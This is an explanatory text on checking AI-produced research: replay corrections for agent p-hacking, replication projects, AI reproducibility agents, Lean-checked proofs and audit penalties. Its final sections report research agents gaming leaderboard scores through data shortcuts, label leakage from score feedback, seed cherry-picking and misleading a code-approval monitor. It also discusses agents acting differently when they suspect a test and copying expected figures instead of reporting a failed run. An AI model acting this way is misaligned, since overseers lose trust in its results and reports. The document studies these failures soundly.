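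Nobody can calculate λ by inspecting the agent, but an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it did before. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, and run the agent's original code on each.
2. Sort them into favourable subsamples, where the p-value is at least as low as the reported one, and all the others.
3. Give some subsamples from each group to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt.
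4. Count how often they choose the original analysis in each group.

For Luna's finding on unemployment benefits, the reported p-value was 0.0123. Luna chose the same analysis on 15.8% of the favourable subsamples and 6.4% of the others. The overall rate isn't the simple average of the two, because favourable results would occur only 1.23% of the time if there were no effect:

overall rate = 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% ≈ 6.5%

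λ = 15.8% ÷ 6.5% ≈ 2.42

corrected p = 2.42 × 0.0123 ≈ 0.030

The finding stayed significant. With the same multiplier, a reported p-value of 0.03 would have become 0.073 and lost its significance.

### What the correction assumes and how well it works

The prompt must not depend on the data, and the original test must be sound. The data must also consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, so the method doesn't cover time series.

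The correction relies heavily on the agent to describe its analysis honestly and accurately, implement it correctly and recognise when another run has chosen the same one. This is a lot to ask, because Lee and colleagues found that AI-written papers often don't match their code. For the minimum-wage experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check Luna's matches.

The agent must also select results in much the same way on small samples as on the full data. In the tests on artificial data, the subsamples had 200 people and the full dataset had 2,000. An agent might notice a pattern among 2,000 people that it would miss among 200, and more reruns wouldn't fix the resulting error.

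This table shows how often GPT-6-Luna's results were significant before and after the correction. "Planned test" means a test of the right outcome, chosen in advance.

| Data | Luna's own p-value | After correction | Planned test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | about 5% expected |
| Real studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | about 5% expected |
| Artificial, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
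| Artificial, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

On null data, the correction lowers the false positive rate to almost exactly the intended level, but it also misses about half of the smaller real effects. Some of these misses occur because, in 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, Luna chose an outcome that the programme didn't affect.

The method gives no estimate when none of the reruns chooses the original analysis. This happened in 19 of 99 artificial datasets with no effect, and the researchers counted those results as not significant. It will happen more often with vague prompts, because they leave the agent more analyses to choose from.

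It also takes a lot of computing. The researchers used 240 to 640 reruns for each dataset in the table, and about 3,000 for the minimum-wage question. If each rerun cost $1.68, as Miao and colleagues' runs did, 240 would cost about $400 and 3,000 about $5,000. A conference could afford this for an important claim but not for every paper.

### Holding back half the data

Sample splitting is much simpler. Someone randomly divides the data in two and gives the agent one half. The agent explores that half freely and commits to one analysis, which someone then runs once on the other half. The p-value from that run needs no correction for the search, because the agent chose the analysis without seeing those data. It doesn't matter how many specifications the agent tried or whether it described its search honestly.

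The disadvantage is that the final test has only half the data. By my calculation, the planned test in the table would detect the smaller effect about 50% of the time on half the data, and the larger one about 86%. The replay correction has almost the same detection rates but needs hundreds of reruns. My figures are a little optimistic, because an agent that sees only half the data would choose the wrong outcome more often.

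Gunsilius and colleagues object that splitting the data restricts the agent's flexibility. This objection matters most for small datasets. The immigration data cover only 46 countries, so each half would have 23, and the result could depend heavily on which countries were in which half. With thousands of participants, I would usually prefer to split the data.

The second half must stay hidden, which is difficult if the dataset is public. An author could also split the data many times and report the split that worked, so a journal or data provider should make the split and keep the second half.

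### What editors can ask for when searching is cheap

Economists usually defend a result with robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as different control variables. In a 2026 working paper, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argue that a few such checks were convincing partly because they took a lot of work. A coding agent can now run hundreds and show the editor only the ones that support the result.

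In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, the blogger dyb summarises Fishman and Sekeres's estimates. An agent reproduced a paper's main analysis in 14 minutes, compared with 40 hours for the fastest human team in a replication project, which makes the search about 172 times faster. To keep the share of false findings at 5%, a journal that used to see 50 checks per paper would need about 7,000. The estimate depends on a single comparison of speeds, and Fishman and Sekeres aren't seriously proposing that journals require that many checks. They argue that journals need something better than a longer list of checks chosen by the author.

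Suppose that half of all hypotheses are true, and that a check succeeds 80% of the time for a true hypothesis and 5% of the time for a false one. A journal requires three successful checks. If an author can run only three independent checks, a false hypothesis will almost never pass. If the author can run 100 and report the best three, a false hypothesis will pass 88% of the time and a true one almost always. Passing then raises the probability that the hypothesis is true only from 50% to 53%.

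If the journal instead picks one check at random from a list fixed in advance, and that check succeeds, the probability rises to 94%. A single random check can therefore provide more evidence than three that the author picked. Real checks overlap because they use the same data, so further random checks would add less than they do in this model.

*Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing* (Sekeres) shows more generally that any fixed number of author-chosen checks becomes worthless as the author's capacity to search grows, while random checks keep their value. According to dyb's summary, a stricter significance threshold is a weaker remedy because it mostly makes authors search harder.

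Fishman and Sekeres want authors to commit to a machine-readable list of every reasonable analysis before anyone sees the results. Ordinary preregistration usually commits them to only one analysis. But an author may still influence what goes on the list, or try many hypotheses and submit the one whose list looks best. Sekeres acknowledges that the model doesn't cover this, and that screening can fail if easier testing also lengthens the list of reasonable analyses.

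### What these methods miss

None of these methods detects fabricated data. A forger can register a plan and then invent data that confirm it. If the forger builds the effect into the whole dataset, it will appear in the hidden half, in the random checks and in most of the agents' analyses.

The methods differ more when a person has made choices before the agent starts. Suppose a researcher has tried 50 analyses by hand, found one that gives a low p-value, and tells an agent to run only that one. The agent will choose it on every subsample, so λ will be 1 and the false finding will keep its low p-value. The m-value could expose this, because it compares the claim with other analyses regardless of how the researcher found it. Preregistration and sample splitting also work, as long as the researcher hasn't already seen the data used for the final test.

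An agent may also behave differently when someone reruns it. The provider may have updated or withdrawn the model, or the agent may notice something odd. In early experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents noticed that the description of the data didn't match the smaller samples, and spent time trying to explain the difference. The team corrected the descriptions, and in the immigration experiment found no sign in the logs that agents noticed the missing countries. But an agent that suspected a test might choose a standard analysis every time, whatever the result. If it had originally selected that same analysis for its low p-value, λ would again come out close to 1. Preregistration and sample splitting avoid this problem because they don't require rerunning the agent.

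## Repeating the work: reproduction, replication and checked proofs

Preregistration, sample splitting and the replay correction all work only if the data are real. Someone other than the author has to repeat the work to check this, and how they repeat it determines which faults they can find.

Reproduction means running the original code on the original data to check whether it produces the reported numbers. It catches an author who reported a better number than the program produced, but a p-hacked result always passes. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) distinguish rerunning the code from re-implementation, in which the checker has the data but writes new code from the paper's description. Re-implementation can also reveal a bug in the original code or a method that differs from the one described in the paper.

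Robustness checks reanalyse the same data in different ways, so they often expose a result that appears in only one specification but rarely detect invented data.

Replication tests the same claim with new data. It can catch both a lucky specification and a forged dataset, because neither influences people who weren't in the original study.

In the earlier example, an AI scientist tests 1,000 hypotheses and finds 80 real effects and 45 false positives. Rerunning its code would confirm all 125 findings. A replication that again detects real effects 80% of the time would confirm 64 of the 80. A false positive has a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction again, so about one of the 45 would replicate. The share of false findings would fall from 36% to under 2%, but 16 real effects would also fail to replicate.

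### What happened when people repeated published studies

In the best-known replication project, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, with samples large enough to detect the original effects. The results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications, and the replicated effects were on average half as large as the original effects (*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, 2015).

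Two larger programmes published their results in April 2026. SCORE, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, drew claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018, and 865 researchers took part. The Institute for Replication organised teams to recheck 110 economics and political science papers from 2022 and 2023, all from journals that require authors to share data and code.

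| Programme | Check | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE | Reproduction | 143 | 54% matched precisely, 74% at least approximately |
| SCORE | Robustness | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| SCORE | Replication | 164 | 49% were significant in the original direction |
| Institute for Replication | Reproduction | 110 | 85% reproduced |
| Institute for Replication | Robustness | 110 | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction |

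Missing data prevented many of SCORE's checks. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that data were available for 24% of a sample of 600 papers. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately, compared with 38% when the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

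Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report that effects in SCORE's replications were smaller than in the original studies, with a median correlation of 0.10 instead of 0.25. Small samples don't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the project repeated only positive results, which are partly luck. The success rate also depends on the definition of success, and ranged from 29% to 75% across the 13 definitions Tyner and colleagues tried.

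The Institute for Replication found clearer traces of selective reporting. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), the published results bunch just above the threshold for significance, but the reanalysed results don't. Overall, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant on reanalysis, but only 45% did when teams changed how a study measured its outcome. The 72% may be too high, because teams with more coding experience found less robustness.

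People who check a study can also game the result, by trying analyses until one makes the finding disappear. The Institute therefore tells its teams to test a paper, not to discredit it. An AI checker needs the same instruction, because the wording of a prompt strongly affects what agents report.

Most of these papers predate AI research agents. About half of the findings SCORE tested failed to replicate, though they were produced without language models, so one failed replication is weak evidence that an author gamed the result. A paper that passes one check may also fail others, since SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to each other.

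### Forecasting which studies will fail

Replications are slow, so researchers have tested whether experts can predict their outcomes. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a study replicates, and the share price serves as an estimate of the probability that it will. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects covering 103 findings. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that the markets were right 73% of the time and simple surveys of experts 66%.

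SCORE had people predict whether the findings of 3,000 papers would replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with 37 replications and reports that prediction markets were typically right 73% of the time and structured group discussions 68%. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives 76% and 78%, based on each method's best-performing metric. On either set of figures, experts do much better than chance but are wrong on roughly a quarter of the papers.

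Software has done worse at predicting replication. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that SCORE's three automated systems couldn't tell replicable claims from the rest. The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds, which it scored by the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and eight of 15 did in the third. In the third round, the replication rate was 61% for the claims the models rated highest and 29% for those they rated lowest. These percentages are rough because the round covered only 41 claims.

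A forecasting program that works from the text of a paper is also vulnerable to laundering, like any AI reviewer.

### Can AI agents do the checking?

Agents are already good at rerunning code. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, built a system in which Claude directs the work and ordinary programs do all the calculations. The system downloads a study's files, repairs problems such as broken file paths and runs the code. It then compares every coefficient in the paper's regression tables with the code's output, rounded to the same number of decimal places.

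They applied it to 384 papers from three leading political science journals. The files were accessible for 251 papers, and 237 of those (94%) reproduced in full. Almost all the failures came from missing or restricted data. The estimated rate for all papers rose from 30% to 80% after the journals began to require that authors deposit their data and, in some cases, that someone run the code before publication. Other research habits may have changed over the same years, but an agent can do little with a paper that comes without files.

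These results don't show how often an agent raises a false alarm, but *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* does, because the right answers to its tasks were known. The 221 tasks came from 54 papers and used only results that came out identically in three manual runs, plus ten that nobody could reproduce because data or code were missing. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3 got 62.1%.

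Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks, so all their errors were on results that do reproduce. Claude Code made at least one such error in 22% of the papers. If 5% of a journal's papers contained invented numbers and Claude Code caught them all, only 19% of the papers it flagged would contain invented numbers. A second run or a human check would clear many of the honest papers, but the journal has to do one of these before it accuses anyone.

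The opposite error appeared when the agents could also read the paper. Claude Code then recognised only 63% of the impossible tasks, and Codex 90%, because they tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis couldn't run. There were only ten of these tasks, with three runs each, but the error is easy to prevent. The agent should get only the data, the code and a list of quantities to calculate, and a separate program should compare its answers with the paper's.

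Rebuilding a study from its description is harder. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from the 2024 ICML conference, the best early agent scored 27% and human experts 41%. Such figures go out of date quickly. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can get published code to run, the best score was 19% in 2024, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 later reached 51%. All of these agents are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

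Checking also involves noticing when a result reproduces but is wrong. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal guidance. The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and both did much better than the AI-led teams.

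The teams without AI also found the most major errors. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led ones, which were the worst at proposing and running robustness checks. PNAS published the trial in 2026 as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, but the working paper came out in 2025, so the teams used much weaker AI than today's coding agents. In a new trial, AI-led teams would probably have caught up at rerunning code. It is harder to guess how they would do at finding errors, since agents often don't look for problems that nobody asked about.

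### When the author and the checker are the same model

Nobody seems to have measured how much worse a model is at checking its own research than another model's. The choice of model should hardly matter for a plain rerun, because the code gives the same number whichever model starts it.

Using a different model as the checker matters more when the checker has to use judgement. Suppose a paper says that the author "removed outliers" but doesn't give the rule. A second copy of the author's model may well choose the same rule, in which case the numbers will match and the journal will conclude that the description was complete. A different model would be more likely to choose another rule and reveal the omission.

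Similarly, a second checker adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. Copies of one model seem to miss nearly the same errors, since repeated runs didn't help in Litvak's test with planted errors.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle this. Several models would each write analyses, researchers would identify the mistakes by hand, and every model would then check every analysis. The mistakes should be the models' own, because errors planted by a person wouldn't show whether a model misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Until then, a journal should use a checker from a different company than the author's model, which requires authors to disclose the model they used.

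### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a much stronger check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the definitions, the theorem statement and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the ones before. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the writing is or how many attempts it took to find the proof.

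The largest test so far is OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

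About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics. This is very weak evidence that checked proofs are safer. More than half of the manuscripts had no code, and all three withdrawals came from one mistake, so the pattern could easily be chance. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

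#### What the kernel certifies

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to read that statement and decide whether it matches the paper's claim. By Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like this theorem but uses natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. The formal statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

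That slip is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, but a slip that makes the statement easier to prove is dangerous. If the code required n to be at least 3 and also at most 2, no number would qualify, and the kernel would accept a trivial proof that establishes nothing about any number. An agent working to get its proof accepted has a reason to find such a loophole.

The formal statement can also be narrower than the paper. Xena counts 290 theorems in the OpenAI release that come with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily miss the difference.

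A more recent release shows a similar gap. In December 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a shape that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous changes but not under smooth ones. One such shape is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the Lean proof establishes that one exists. The six accompanying papers also claim, among other things, that there are infinitely many. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) notes that the Lean proof takes a different route from the lead paper. The proof therefore confirms that paper's central conclusion but doesn't check its argument.

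Reading the statement can be a large job in itself. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code. According to the Xena post, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them, and considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is reasonable evidence against errors that make the theorem false, but not against errors that make it easier to prove.

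Running the checker can also be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the same author could check it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

#### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is software, and a bug in it can let a false proof through. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof, produced with AI assistance, exploited a bug in the kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they published a fix one hour after receiving the bug report.

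Other programmers have written their own kernels, and Lean (2026) points out that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. One of these, nanoda, didn't have the July bug but did have another, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Lean's release notes describe a later bug that the official kernel and nanoda shared, although the developers believe a third kernel, lean4lean, was unaffected. Two checkers written by different people in different programming languages can still make the same mistake, so an important proof should go through at least three.

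#### Whether the theorem matters

The kernel accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it accepts a proof of a famous theorem. An agent could therefore produce thousands of checked theorems that nobody needs, the mathematical equivalent of the NHANES papers. Showing that a theorem was worth proving requires a person's judgment or an independently chosen list of open problems.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and wouldn't claim to know that a result is true before studying the proof. Relying on Lean is good enough for judging whether an author has gamed the result, but it is a poor substitute for studying the proof when the purpose of the research is to understand why something is true.

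### How often to audit, and how large a penalty

Most research has no formal statement to prove, and repeating all of it would be too expensive. *PaperRepro* (2026), which describes a system of agents that automates such checks, notes that reproducing 110 social science papers took 347 researchers. A journal or conference could instead audit a random sample and penalise the authors it catches.

Let a be the share of papers it audits, d the chance that an audit detects gaming, G what the author gains by gaming, and L the penalty. An author who games is caught with probability a·d and pays L. Otherwise the author keeps G. Gaming stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

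a·d·L > (1 − a·d)·G

With a = 0.1 and d = 0.6, the chance of being caught is 6%, and the penalty must be at least 0.94 ÷ 0.06, or about 16, times the gain.

| Papers audited | Gaming detected per audit | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 166 |
| 10% | 60% | 16 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 50% | 60% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.7 |

Taking back the gain isn't enough by itself, because if L is zero, an author who games still comes out ahead on average unless every attempt fails.

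The detection rate depends on the kind of gaming. Rerunning the code detects almost no p-hacking, so no realistic penalty would deter it. Replication has a much higher detection rate, but a journal that penalised every failed replication would punish many honest authors. It makes more sense to withdraw credit for a finding that fails to replicate, and to penalise authors only when there is evidence in the logs or code that they hid something.

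False alarms raise the necessary penalty, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an audit wrongly convicts an honest author with probability f, the condition becomes

a·(d − f)·L > (1 − a·d)·G

If f is 22%, the share of papers in which Claude Code made an error, the penalty has to be about 25 times the gain instead of 16. Mistaken convictions alone would then make an honest author lose, on average, more than half of what a dishonest one hopes to gain. A journal therefore needs a person to confirm each finding before it imposes a penalty.

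Audits also take time. ICML accepted about 6,560 papers in 2026, so a 10% audit would cover 656 of them. The Institute for Replication's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each paper. At that rate, the audit would take about 8,500 team-days, which is unrealistic unless AI agents do most of the work.

An organiser can get more from each audit by concentrating on doubtful papers. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a project that used a market to choose which experiments to repeat. Among the 26 experiments in its analysis of forecasts, expert beliefs had a moderately strong correlation with outcomes, at about 0.48. Some audits should still be chosen at random, because otherwise authors will learn to write papers that forecasters trust.

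### Who pays when the author is an agent

Penalties deter people because they care about their money and their careers. An AI agent has neither, and its operator can restart it with no memory of having been caught. So the penalty has to fall on whoever runs the agent and benefits from the paper.

Individual accountability may be hard to arrange. The 722 manuscripts list only "OpenAI" as their author, so no individual mathematician's reputation depends on them. A company spokesperson said of an earlier result that "we take responsibility for the correctness of these results" (Scientific American, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). This is better than nobody taking responsibility, but three withdrawals out of 722 do very little harm to a large company, while a named researcher with three withdrawn papers could lose their job.

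One solution is to make the penalty grow with the number of papers. Suppose a venue cancels all of a laboratory's papers if an audit catches it gaming one of them. With a 6% chance of detection per paper, a laboratory that games 10 papers has a 46% chance of losing them all, and one that games 50 has a 95% chance. A laboratory that games 16 papers can expect about six to survive, which is the maximum, and gaming more lowers the expected number. This rule wouldn't stop someone from gaming a few papers, but it removes the advantage of producing hundreds. It works only if the laboratory can't submit under many names, so the venue has to verify who is behind each submission.

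A venue could also require a deposit that it returns after the audit period. If a publication is worth $1,000 to its author and the venue audits 10% of papers, the deposit would have to be about $16,000 to deter gaming, which few students could pay. At a 50% audit rate, it would be about $2,300. Cheaper checking by AI agents therefore matters for fairness too, because a venue that audits more often can set penalties that honest authors can afford to risk.

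## Safety research graded by a score

Audits and replications take a lot of work because someone has to check whether a paper's claims are true. For some research, a program can do this. On an outcome-gradable task, the agent submits something that an evaluator can score automatically, such as a model trained to be more honest. The agent can't raise its score by writing well, but it can still game the score.

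### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI models become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work that they can't fully judge. Researchers study this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisors. The small model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model trains on those labels. The aim is for the larger model to perform better than the small one.

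*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in April, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. Each agent ran its own experiments and shared findings and code with the others. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The agents never had the correct labels. They sent predictions to a server, which returned a score called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

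PGR = (achieved − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "achieved" is the larger model's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the larger model to 70% has a PGR of (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.5. If the larger model only matches the teacher, the PGR is 0, and if it does worse, the PGR is negative.

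Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, these scores correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000, while two people working eight-hour days would have worked about 112 hours. The agents were also free to invent methods, so the comparison is better evidence of what $18,000 of agent work can achieve than of whether agents are better researchers than people.

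The researchers then applied two of the agents' best methods to tasks in which the models judge whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which is still twice the human figure. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at judging programs. It relied on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for programs.

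Wen and colleagues also tried one method, which had scored 0.78 in the main task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The result improved by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that asking the model only to choose between A and B drew too little information from it. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't work at full scale, but a score of 0.97 on two small models doesn't show that they do.

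### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of them.

Some agents used shortcuts in the data. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. In programming, agents grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Agents also bypassed the programming task by running the programs to see whether they worked.

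The server's scores leaked information too. If an agent changes a single prediction and its score rises, the new prediction must be right. Agents used this to recover the labels of the examples they were least sure about.

Agents also trained models with the same method but many random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a training run. They kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.

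Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often an agent can submit helped only when the limit was extremely tight, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

This table helps to explain why. It shows how far the best of several runs will lead the average if the runs are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, bell-shaped noise. The last column assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point of accuracy, which is 0.05 of PGR in the earlier example.

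| Equally good runs | Best run's average lead, in standard deviations | Inflation of PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.16 |

Limiting an agent to 10 submissions instead of 100 removes only about 39% of the score inflation from luck, because most of that inflation comes from the first few tries. A limit does even less against shortcuts, since an agent that has found one may need only a single submission to use it.

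Luck can't explain the main result, because with noise of 0.05, the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 would be about 15 standard deviations. But luck can easily determine which of a hundred similar methods scores highest.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had stronger defences. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten common faults out of small open models, one fault at a time. Each attempt could use about half an hour of training on one processor.

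The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and they never saw the test questions. Before training, they had to briefly describe their method, and the system froze that description as a kind of preregistration. An AI monitor read the code and blocked methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

On each of three to five benchmarks, the team measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. They combined these shares into one score using a geometric mean, which multiplies the results instead of adding them. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

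| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
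| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The team chose which method to try on larger models partly by its result on the withheld benchmark, so the final measurement needed a test that had played no part in that choice. The team used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the response. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost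 all of these audits.

Higher leaderboard scores didn't always mean safer models. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. Moving from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore brought no measurable gain in safety. For prompt injection, it brought only 0.4 points of the total 6.6-point gain. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two faults, so they can't tell whether the extra leaderboard score came from luck, overfitting or an improvement too small for the audit to detect.

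Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the check for degradation because its samples were too small to distinguish drops of that size from noise. Anthropic's statement that the methods did not degrade the models' other abilities is therefore too generous. Another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says more carefully that the methods "largely" preserved general ability.

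#### The comparison with human researchers

The team also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest favored the agents. The people submitted a written plan and never saw a result, while the agents learned from about 150 scored attempts. The best of 150 equally good attempts would score more than 2.6 standard deviations above the average through luck alone. Some human ideas also scored zero because they damaged the model's other abilities, which their authors could have noticed and fixed after one trial run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

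The figures also depend on what the agents are compared with. For deception, six researchers' ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents' methods 85%, but Anthropic notes that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Both of those methods had the same core idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. A fairer experiment would give people the same number of scored attempts, or allow the agents only one.

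In a final test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is much better than April's result at production scale, but the agent was optimizing for the same Petri score that the team reported. The released model's training also covered far more than these ten faults.

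#### Looking for cheats in the transcripts

After the runs, the team had AI models read all 1,601 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. One model split each transcript into pieces and rated how suspicious each piece was from 1 to 5. If any piece was rated 4 or higher, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the whole transcript.

The review confirmed cheating attempts in 39 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the monitor that approved the code. Some transcripts contained more than one kind of attempt. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheats became a method the team reported.

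The 2.4% covers only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning may not. The final reviewer was also the same model as the agents, so it may have applied the same standards for what is acceptable. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench, a benchmark for finding such cheats, and concluded that current research agents can't locate them well enough. Transcripts help, as logs helped the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested, but a low count of detected cheats doesn't prove that a run was honest.

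### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describes three of its own runs in more detail. In each, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

The team's main tool is a check-in that copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would act differently if there were no competition. A judge model then rates how closely the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted.

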